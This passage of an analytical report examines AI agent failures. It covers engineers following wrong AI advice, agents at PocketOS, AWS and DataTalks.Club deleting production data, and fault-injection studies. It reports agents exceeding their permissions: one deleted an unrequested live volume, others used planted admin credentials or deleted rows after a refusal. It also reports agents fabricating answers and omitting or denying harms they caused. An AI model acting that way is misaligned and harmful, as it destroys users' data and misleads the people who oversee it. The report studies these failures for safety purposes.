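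Meta claimed that a person could have given the same advice, but the same wrong answer might have been less persuasive from a colleague. In the study's last experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. However, the human advisers were other participants, not experienced engineers, and the AI advisers were trying to persuade. In the first experiment, the participants were undergraduates, and the questions were hard enough that a similar group had answered only 47 percent correctly.

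Bad advice may also stop people from asking someone who knows. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in five experiments that access to mostly wrong AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" as an answer. People gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. Putting money at stake partly corrected this, so engineers accountable for an outage may be more careful than the participants.

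Other research suggests that people don't readily follow bad AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect AI advice in only 9 percent of trials, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the result.

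Automation bias is a plausible explanation for what happened at Meta and Amazon, but nobody has shown that it is correct. Either engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki or asking a colleague instead. The explanation would be stronger if either engineer had ignored a warning sign, but neither company has described one.

### Why human approval did not help

Companies often require a person to approve an agent's actions. Agents that act on systems directly, like those in the next section, can do damage when this step is missing. At Meta and Amazon, a person took the harmful step, so in a sense a person had already approved it. Meta's agent skipped one possible check by posting its advice without permission, but an employee still had to decide to follow it. The employee did so even though the answer had a footer identifying its author as a bot, a warning that Sam's emails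 to Cursor customers lacked.

Approval works only if the person can recognize a wrong answer. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested this with 86 programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. Each saw short functions with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that checks whether a function's result is right. They recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. They were equally confident in both cases. They took 97 seconds on average to wrongly accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to spot one.

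Explanations did not improve the programmers' accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion did, programmers were more confident than they were with no explanation, and less accurate than they were with a complete one. The assertions came from older models, and programmers reviewing unfamiliar exercises don't know the code as well as engineers know their own systems. Still, the tasks were small and the participants could see all the code, whereas an engineer checking advice about a large service has to look elsewhere for much of the evidence.

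A second reviewer may help less than expected. If each reviewer independently catches 49 percent of errors, two will catch 1 − 0.51², or about 74 percent. But some errors are much harder to notice. One function in the study returned the items that two lists have in common, and its incorrect assertion failed only when an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, and at that rate two independent reviewers would catch it about 19 percent of the time. Kaufman and Murali also found no evidence that more experienced programmers did better, so a rule requiring senior engineers to sign off, such as the one Amazon denies introducing, may not help much on its own.

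Reviewers who rely on the same wiki are even less independent. A better check uses evidence the agent did not supply, such as the current configuration, a test on a copy of the system, or an answer from the team that runs the service. These checks take effort, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when correcting them took more work. Engineers can't realistically check every answer this way, so companies should reserve these checks for changes that could affect many users or expose private data.

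Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that in November it also revised its expectations for engineers to emphasize results for customers over how much AI they use. That may give engineers one less reason to accept an AI's answer too quickly. But Amazon also says its systems let an error spread too far, and that requires a technical fix. If a change reaches 1 percent of servers first and reverses automatically when errors rise, even a mistake that everyone thought was correct may affect only a few customers.

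## Agents that destroyed data while fixing a small fault

At Meta and Amazon, bad advice did damage only because an engineer followed it, but an agent with permission to act can do damage directly. In April 2026, one such agent responded to a login problem in a test system by deleting a company's live database.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing changes. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. He posted it the next day, when he did not know whether he would get the data back, and he mostly blames two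 of his suppliers.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch, roughly like a rejected password. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used a credential that Crane had issued for another purpose. The volume held the live production database that customers relied on, along with its backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

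Within 10 minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether it could recover the data.

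By the time Crane wrote, his customers were operating again with large gaps in their records, and he had been waiting 30 hours for an answer. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* calls this a 30-hour outage, which isn't quite what Crane described, and the gaps lasted longer than that. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data.

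This is the borderline kind of coupled failure described at the start of this report, because the credential problem had only interrupted a task in a test system.

### How a test problem reached production

Crane had created the credential to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. He complained that every Railway credential was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers could limit a credential to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that this option was not obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

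Abdelwahab and Crane may both be partly right. Except for a login scheme for outside apps, the limits Abdelwahab lists control where a credential works, while Crane also wanted to control what it could do there. If the domains belonged to the live service, a credential limited to production might have allowed both managing them and deleting the production volume.

The programming interface the agent used also had no confirmation step and deleted the volume at once. In Railway's dashboard, a customer who deleted a volume had to confirm it and then had 48 hours to reverse it. Immediate deletion made some sense when the callers were scripts, because a person had decided in advance what each script would do. It was much more dangerous with an agent, which chooses its actions as it goes. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface.

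Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself. Crane says such a copy protects against nothing that matters, which is a little too harsh. It would help after a bad edit to the data, but it is useless when the whole volume is deleted. The data survived because Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made backups look unavailable in Railway's own interface, which may be one reason Crane waited so long for an answer.

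Customers can't count on this kind of recovery. A later customer, who had erased data with a command inside the database, asked for the same help in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because the agent at PocketOS had deleted a whole volume.

Crane's project also had written safety rules for the agent, but *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on reconstructing AI-related losses for insurers, notes that no technical control enforced the boundary around production, either in the agent's access or in the storage of the backups.

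### The written confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It listed the principles it had broken, including "I guessed instead of verifying". Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing", and much of the press coverage repeated it.

The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model generated it after the event, in answer to a question that presupposed a mistake, and could draw on the rules and the known outcome. Some of it can be checked independently, such as the statement that nobody had requested a deletion. But there is no other evidence that the agent "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. The confession may also overstate the agent's fault, because the main safety rule it quotes forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and did not literally cover storage volumes.

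Other agents omit or deny the harm they cause, and whether they disclose it may depend largely on whether someone asks. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models on them. In sessions where the model caused harm, the final message omitted or denied it in 77 of 136 cases for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

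Crane's post gives the deletion command and the confession but not the steps that led to them. A record of what the agent read and wrote before the deletion would be better evidence. Wang and colleagues had another model examine 164 harmful sessions. They found that in 64 of them, the hazard appeared in something the agent had already read, but the agent never identified it as a hazard in writing before acting.

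### Kiro and the AWS interruption

Four months earlier, in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, according to *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

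Amazon calls this "user error, not AI error". By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, but a misconfigured role gave the engineer involved broader permissions than expected. Amazon says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

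The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon referred to "both instances" in its comment for the original article, but in its later rebuttal it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon, which sells Kiro, has not explained why Kiro treated deleting the environment as the best course. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted it too, but that explains only why Kiro was able to.

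This case is less informative than its fame suggests. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", but neither side has described the issue, so it is hard to judge whether the repair was out of proportion. Nobody has reported lost data. Replacing a broken environment is a normal repair in cloud computing, where engineers often design servers to be disposable. This repair causes problems if the environment contains something that the rebuilding instructions omit, or if rebuilding takes much longer than a smaller fix.

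### A missing file on a new laptop

On February 26, 2026, DataTalks.Club, an online course community run by Alexey Grigorev, lost its database. Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. He had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated his existing infrastructure as missing and began creating everything again.

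Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied over the archive from his old computer for the agent to use for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the real course platform. It decided that removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting them one at a time, and ran a command that destroys everything listed in the state file.

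The command removed the servers, the network, the database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours.

Grigorev blames himself, with some reason. The agent had advised him to keep his new project separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also saw the agent's plan to use the destroy command and thought it logical. The plan would have made sense with the first state file, but the command became disastrous when the file changed.

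### Mistaking a fault for a disposable environment

Deleting data is a good repair if it will clear the fault, nobody needs the deleted data, and the deletion affects nothing else. The agents seem to have assumed that at least one of these conditions held without checking.

It is not obvious why deleting stored data would fix the credential problem at PocketOS. One possible reason is that some database software sets its password only when it starts with an empty volume, so developers often fix a password mismatch on their own machines by deleting the volume and starting again. The agent may have done the same thing where the data mattered, though nobody has shown that this was its reasoning.

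Kiro's reported choice to "delete and recreate" the environment fits the pattern most directly, since it depends on the environment being replaceable. Grigorev's case fits less well, because the duplicates were disposable and the agent was wrong about which resources the command would remove.

Destructive commands are often harmless. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that deleted tables from production databases while debugging. Nothing was lost, because in both cases the developer had recently created the table as scratch space and meant to rebuild it. These agents also had access to production and no approval step, so nothing in the setup would have stopped them if the tables had been needed.

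An unexplained fault should make an agent less confident that it knows what it can safely delete, because the fault may mean that the agent misunderstands the system. Mismatched credentials can mean that part of a test system is connected to the wrong environment. Terraform's plan to build everything from scratch meant that its record of the infrastructure was wrong. Deleting before diagnosing the fault also destroys evidence that might have explained it.

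It is hard to say how common such repairs are. Wang and colleagues sorted 199 agent incidents by cause and labeled only two as "failure escalation", in which the attempt to recover from an error causes the harm. But they gave each incident only one label, for the cause closest to the agent's decision. They labeled Grigorev's case "wrong target", along with 24 others, some of which may also have begun as repairs.

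### What a wrong guess costs

Reversibility and scope should have changed these choices even if the agents were fairly sure of their diagnosis. Let *p* be the probability that a deletion hits something people need, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of stopping to ask. Deleting without asking makes sense only if

p × L < C, or equivalently p < C / L

Suppose, for illustration, that asking before a deletion costs $100 in lost time and that losing a live database costs $200,000. Deleting without asking then saves money on average only if the agent is wrong in fewer than one in 2,000 deletions. If an undo function reduces the loss to $1,000, that limit rises to one in 10.

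At PocketOS, *C* was close to zero because the fault affected only a test system, which could have stayed broken all weekend. The agent could have lowered *p* by checking which services used the volume. It could also have tested the same idea without deleting anything by creating a new, empty volume for staging. Kiro could perhaps have kept the old environment until the new one worked. Terraform can list what a destroy command would remove, and Grigorev's database would have been on the list.

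The agents also chose actions that affected far more than the faults did. One deleted an entire volume because of a credential problem, and another replaced an entire environment. Grigorev's agent first deleted items one at a time, which was slow but limited any mistake to one item, and then switched to a command that deleted everything at once.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) measured how much an undo function helps. The researchers gave small open models routine tasks that contained hazards, on nine kinds of database, and checked whether protected records were permanently lost. With default settings, agents destroyed protected records on Apache Cassandra in 62 of 432 trials, but all of the records could be restored because Cassandra saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table. On PostgreSQL, which has no such default, agents permanently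 destroyed protected records in 59 of 432 trials. The recovery on Cassandra ran within seconds of the mistake, so the test does not show whether the records could still be restored if nobody noticed for a week.

The experiment also supports Crane's complaint about backups. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the agents destroyed only a backup table stored next to the original. This is partly due to the design of the tasks, since one task was to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. But agents also deleted the backup when someone had only asked them to free up space.

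### Bad judgment or bad permissions?

Crane blamed the design of Railway and Cursor more than the model, and Amazon blamed only permissions. Abdelwahab accepted that Railway's interface needed changing but also wrote that the agent had misinterpreted its task. Everyone except Grigorev had a commercial or legal reason to blame someone or something else.

The agent's failure to ask and its broad credential both explain the data loss at PocketOS. Stopping to ask would have prevented the harm that day. So would a credential that worked only for domains, because the agent's attempt would have ended in an error message. It therefore makes little sense to call either one the real cause, but a narrower credential would also stop later mistakes, including a person's.

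Some experimental evidence suggests that an agent's surroundings affect harm more than the choice of model does. Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of reported incidents, nearly all with a control version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the original report. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it. Differences between the replications explained 75 percent of the variation in harm, compared with 2 percent for differences between models.

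The replications also differed in their tasks and in how visible the hazard was, so this does not mean that permissions explain 75 percent. Kaya and colleagues found a larger role for the model. With default settings, permanent loss ranged from 3 to 17 percent across models and from 0 to 16 percent across databases. Their models were small and probably more uneven than the leading ones.

Neither study settles the cases in this section. Wang and colleagues built cloud versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions but never reproduced the harm, even after revising the tests and trying weaker models. They think the public reports leave out too much of what the agent had seen beforehand. The original decisions may also have been ones that the same model would rarely repeat.

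Restricting an agent's permissions does not reliably prevent data loss. When Kaya and colleagues gave agents the restricted access that database vendors recommend, the loss of original records fell to zero on two systems, but on PostgreSQL it occurred in 21 of 432 trials with or without the restriction. The restricted role could not drop or empty a table but could still delete its rows, and some agents did that after a refusal. The restricted agents also sometimes found an administrator's credential that the researchers had planted, and they used it in 24 of the 106 trials in which they saw it. Restricting an agent's own account therefore does little good if the agent can reach a more powerful credential, as one could at PocketOS.

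Written rules were even less effective. Wang and colleagues repeated the relevant rule in the user's message on the replications that each model had failed most often, and the agents still caused harm in 67 to 80 percent of sessions. A warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence cut the harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though other models still caused harm in up to 62 percent of sessions. A warning from Railway's interface that the volume held live customer data might therefore have changed the agent's decision, even with no person there to confirm it.

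In the same study, no model caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm risky actions. But this user approved only what the task asked for and never got tired or distracted. Grigorev, who knew Terraform well enough to teach it, read what his agent was about to do and let the command run. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform in case he misreads a plan again, and restores one every day to check that it works.

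Better models may make these mistakes less often, but they still make them. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

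## Experiments on agents whose tools fail

The public accounts of Kiro and PocketOS are too incomplete to show why the agents acted as they did. Researchers can learn more from experiments in which they give an agent a task, break one of its tools on purpose, and compare the result with a run in which the tool works. Engineers call this *fault injection* and have long used it to test ordinary software.

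### How to break a tool

In most of these experiments, researchers place a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes requests and answers along until a chosen moment, when it returns something other than the tool's answer. The agent itself is unchanged, so researchers can repeat the run with the same fault at the same point.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter that makes the tool reject the agent's call, and wrong data in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing. The first three give the agent an error message. With the fourth, the call appears to succeed, and the agent has to infer from the content that something is wrong.

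Faults also differ in how long they last. A second attempt would get past one of Kraishan's timeouts. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussions about open-source tool servers. All but 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred in their runs were permanent. They call the mix a stress test because people are more likely to report a problem that persists.

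Researchers also disagree about what counts as recovery. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) checked the final state of a simulated service, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat. Kraishan compared the final state with the one the same model reached in a run without a fault. This avoids attributing a failure to the fault when the model could not do the task anyway, but two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3 percent of the time. A 60 percent recovery rate in faulty runs is therefore only 3.3 percentage points below the match rate between fault-free runs.

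Iannillo and colleagues had a language model score each run out of 10. This scoring sometimes rewarded agents for ignoring their tools. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) has the most useful scoring for this report, sorting final answers into correct answers, honest failures and fabrications. A plain success rate does not distinguish honest failures from fabrications, although only a fabrication misleads whoever acts on it.

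### Readable and silent errors

Kraishan gave six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In some trials the fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool, which left 1,694 of 1,920 trials to analyze. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the tool's answer as a problem.

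Agents reported a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an error message and 58.8 percent of trials with plausible wrong data. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials in which the tool had worked, so some of their reports about wrong data may have been false alarms that happened to be right. The rates for the three kinds of error message were within one percentage point of one another, although each kind calls for a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content. Telling two Claude models to check every result made no measurable difference.

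Kaynar and colleagues studied what happens after an agent misses an error. They tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults, using real files and databases. Overall, the agents got the right answer in 45.6 percent of runs and fabricated an answer in 17.3 percent. Fabrication was most common, at 38.3 percent, when a tool returned only part of the data. In one run, an agent added up half of the sales records and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. When the operating system refused to open a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3 percent of runs and admitted failure in 78.1 percent.

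They call the mechanism *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it and builds an answer on it. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7 percent of runs, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that agents keep retrying and finally invent something under pressure.

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded an agent's run and replayed it with one tool response changed. In one of their 120 scenarios, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labeled with its year. Three of five agents presented it as current. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised success on timeouts from as low as 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. Retries barely helped with old data, the same kind of fault as Amazon's outdated wiki, because a tool that returns an old figure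 once will usually return it again.

Silent errors in messages between agents also cause problems. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with 15,882 such messages, and 80.2 percent of those runs failed. Most of the failures gave no immediate sign when part of a message was missing, but every failure was immediately visible when the final handoff of evidence never arrived.

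| Study | Measure | Readable error | Silent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Agent treated the result as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Agent fabricated an answer | 15.3% (file access denied) | 38.3% (partial data) |
| Mazumder and Lia | Agent handled the fault correctly | 92% | 47.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Failure came with no immediate sign | 0% (final handoff lost) | 76.2% (content missing) |

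The rows measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are very informative. But four groups using different tasks and models reached the same conclusion, which makes it the best-supported result in this literature.

Gupta's results seem to conflict with this, because rate limits did more harm in his tests than partial responses. But he ran only 80 tests of each fault, and agents failed 5 with rate limits, 2 with partial responses and 1 with timeouts. He also scored only the service's final state, and bad data often changes what an agent reports rather than what it does. Kraishan found this too. After a silent error, final states matched the fault-free run 60.4 percent of the time, close to the normal 63.3 percent, even though agents missed 41 percent of the errors.

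Kaynar and colleagues had some success with a monitor that pairs a stronger model with code that checks whether the figures in an answer appear in any tool output. It raised correct answers to 56.3 percent and cut fabrication to 10.8 percent. An earlier version only asked a model whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The code would probably fail to catch the $32,000 total, because that figure was a correct sum of the records the tool had returned.

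### Larger models and longer reasoning

Most of these experiments used models much weaker than the strongest now available, so it matters whether better models cope better with faults. Iannillo and colleagues compared two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in 1,350 runs on 25 tasks. Faults cut the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it completed 91.1 percent of runs with faults, while the smaller model completed 95.6 percent.

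This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The margin of error on the share each model kept is wide enough to hide a difference of about a third in either direction. The larger model also encountered more faults per run (4.6 versus 3.9). Nearly all the faults were permanent, so some tasks may have become impossible, and a low score on those tasks would reflect the lost tool rather than the agent's judgment.

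In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, the larger of two Llama models gave more correct answers than the smaller one (33.0 percent against 18.9) and fabricated less. These figures are not adjusted for how well each model does when nothing is broken, so the larger model may be better at the task without being better at handling faults. They are therefore compatible with the gpt-oss result.

The evidence on reasoning conflicts more directly. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which deliberate at length before answering, with related models that do not. The reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. However, Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose by 8.3 points when they stopped their agents from reasoning step by step.

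Part of the explanation may be that Kraishan compared separately trained models, whereas Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same models worked. Kraishan's measure also counts only problems that an agent mentions, so a reasoning model that spotted a bad value and worked around it without saying so would count as having missed it. That would fit the pattern of fewer reports and more changes of course.

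The design of the system around the model may matter more, but the evidence is uneven. Gupta compared ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, with Reflexion, which also has the agent reflect on its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could be due to chance. Iannillo and colleagues found signs that some agent frameworks tolerate faults better than others, though the number of faults also differed between frameworks.

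Zhou and colleagues report a much larger effect. Adding a second path between agents rescued 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the second path carried an undamaged copy of the evidence that the fault had removed. The result is still a counterexample to Perrow's distrust of redundancy, although the redundancy stopped helping when the same fault reached every path.

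### The same error in a different place

An agent's software determines how an error reaches the model, usually by leaving it in the tool's reply as one more entry in a long conversation. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) delivered the same errors in different ways to 13 open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some errors were temporary, so the agent should repeat the call. Others pointed to a mistake the agent should correct, and the rest were permanent refusals, after which it should stop and tell the user.

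Five of the first six models retried the call after a temporary failure in at most 37 percent of cases when the error was left in the tool's reply. When the researchers instead deleted the failed attempt from the conversation and described it in a note attached to the user's request, the same five models responded correctly almost every time.

As a side effect, the deletion made Llama models much less likely to stop after a permanent refusal. Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped in 95 percent of cases, but in only 2 percent after the deletion. It stopped in every case when the failed attempt stayed in the conversation and the note arrived as a new message. Stronger wording did not help. A smaller Llama model told "Do not call any tool again" stopped in 0 of 60 cases. A developer who deletes failed attempts from an agent's history to save space could therefore make the agent keep calling a service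 that has already refused it.

The researchers then built the new-message version into the software that runs the model. On readable errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, the success rate rose by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. On Kraishan's tasks, the change made no measurable difference, perhaps because better advice at one step has little effect on the final state of a long task. The software also had trouble recognizing errors and gave correct advice for only 29.8 percent of the readable errors in ToolMaze.

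Still, specific advice at the moment of failure changed behavior, while Kraishan's general instruction to check results did not. This fits the replications of real incidents in the previous section, where a warning that named the hazard had more effect than a repeated rule.

Most of the ToolMaze gain came from getting models to retry after temporary faults. That helps with the task, but the note states that a retry "is expected to succeed", when a single error message rarely shows whether a fault will pass in a second or has taken down a whole region. In a large outage, the same note could encourage thousands of agents to retry at once.

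### A one-second delay in ChatDev

Faults can also grow inside a system made of several agents. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, paused a single model call for one second and measured how much longer the whole run took. They define

amplification = (run time with the fault − run time without it) / injected delay

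An amplification of 1 means a one-second pause made the run one second longer. The ratio measures only time, not errors, cost or load on other services.

The experiment covered 30 programming tasks, each run five times under every condition. In a minimal workflow, where one agent writes a plan and another writes the code, the average amplification was 1.05, so the pause added about its own length. ChatDev is a larger system whose agents act as the staff of a software company and handle design, coding and testing by talking to each other. Its average amplification was 48.1 and its median was 13.9. Delaying a message between two agents instead gave an average of 59.2 and a median of 6.6.

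An average far above the median means that a few runs became much longer. For example, if five runs grew by 2, 8, 14, 20 and 196 seconds, the average would be 48 and the median 14. The median therefore better describes a typical run.

Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the amplification to effects that cascade through later conversations, but they do not explain the gap between average and median. A pause does not change what a message says, so it is not obvious why it would make later agents do more work. Ordinary variation may account for part of the amplification, because ChatDev's agents say different things each time, and a run that happens to need another round of testing takes much longer with or without a pause. Because the divisor is one second, each extra second counts as a full unit of amplification.

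A longer delay would help separate the two explanations. If the system does multiply delays, a 10-second pause would produce about the same ratio, but random variation would contribute only a tenth as much to it. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs, as Kraishan did, would also show how much of the 48.1 is noise. Until someone runs such a test, the ChatDev figure is weak evidence that agents amplify delays.

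### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied the full records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems to find where each error began and what the agents did about it. They did not inject any faults. Anthropic's Claude read and labeled the records, and no person has checked its labels against an independent reading.

Errors typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, often as a bad decision or an invented fact. In 68 runs the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 others they acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one, an agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

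An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, just under a third. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but never fully removed the false belief or faulty plan behind the trouble. A new plan usually changed the next step but kept the false belief, so the same loop came back in another form. Restoring the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

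The "never" is weaker evidence against the agents than it sounds, because the sample contains only failed runs. A run in which agents found and removed the error would probably have succeeded and been left out. Wu's audit rules scored zero for a similar reason. Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe several runs in which agents repaired one error before a different one caused the failure, so agents can correct their own errors at least sometimes.

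A search of the raw records, which did not depend on Claude's labels, found something closer to a coupled failure. In 26 of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the directing agent crashed. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. Ordinary code hid the fault, as it did with the weekly review in Wu's assistant.

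### Harm to the service

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether one agent finished one task. In an outage, the agent's effect on the service and its other users also matters, and finishing the task can conflict with protecting them. Gupta lists abandoning a task after a rate limit as a failure, but an overloaded service may be better off if the agent gives up.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related criticism that agent benchmarks can miss unauthorized changes to shared data. Wang, Wen and colleagues give an example from outside their sample. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. A success score would record the failed task but not the renamed account. In 92 of the 95 runs in their sample, agents touched no shared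 system.

The closest measurement of harm is *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which counts the duplicate charges, emails, deployments and other actions that agents make. When a request to charge a customer times out, for example, the agent does not know whether the charge went through. Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services. If the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models nearly always checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of runs. If the request was still in progress, the check found nothing, the agent often sent the request again, and the action happened twice in 56 percent of runs.

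Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose an agent always completes the task within 10 minutes, even if its first request never arrives. It must then send a second request within those 10 minutes. Now suppose the first request does arrive, but takes an hour. For the first 10 minutes the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost, so it still sends the second one, and the customer pays twice. Waiting works only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take, and an overloaded service may have no such limit.

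The remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that lets a service recognize two requests as the same one. When every simulated service accepted keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. Without keys, the damage is easy to overlook because agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs in which they duplicated something.

Safeguards also reduced repeated actions in two smaller experiments. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), duplicates on one task rose from 20 to 72 percent of runs as faults became more severe. Checking before each retry lowered these figures to 0 and 20 percent. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted actions partway through. Two simpler setups each repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, while a setup with full safeguards never repeated it.

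Duplicates do lasting harm, but they are a separate problem from load. The best evidence on load is a small test by Woo and colleagues, in which a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. When errors reached the agent in the usual way, it sent an average of 7.7 requests running on one Qwen model and 3.8 on a larger one. The agent also invented a results file in 5 of 12 runs. When the researchers changed how errors reached the agent, it sent one request and reported the refusal every time.

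Four to eight requests per task can be enough to prolong an outage. In Zhang and Wang's experiment, scripted clients that made at most four attempts kept an overloaded server from recovering. But the coding agent was tested on only six tasks per model, and its service was refusing access rather than overloaded, so nobody measured how the extra requests affected other users.

The retry experiments by Zhang and Wang and by Pandey and Singh overloaded a service, but their clients were scripts. The other experiments use real agents, but their tools do not slow down when more requests arrive. A combined experiment would connect several hundred agents and some ordinary clients to one server, overload it briefly, and measure how long the ordinary clients wait for normal service to return. Repeating it with scripts in place of the agents would show how much the agents' own decisions add to that wait.

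## AI agents as first responders to incidents

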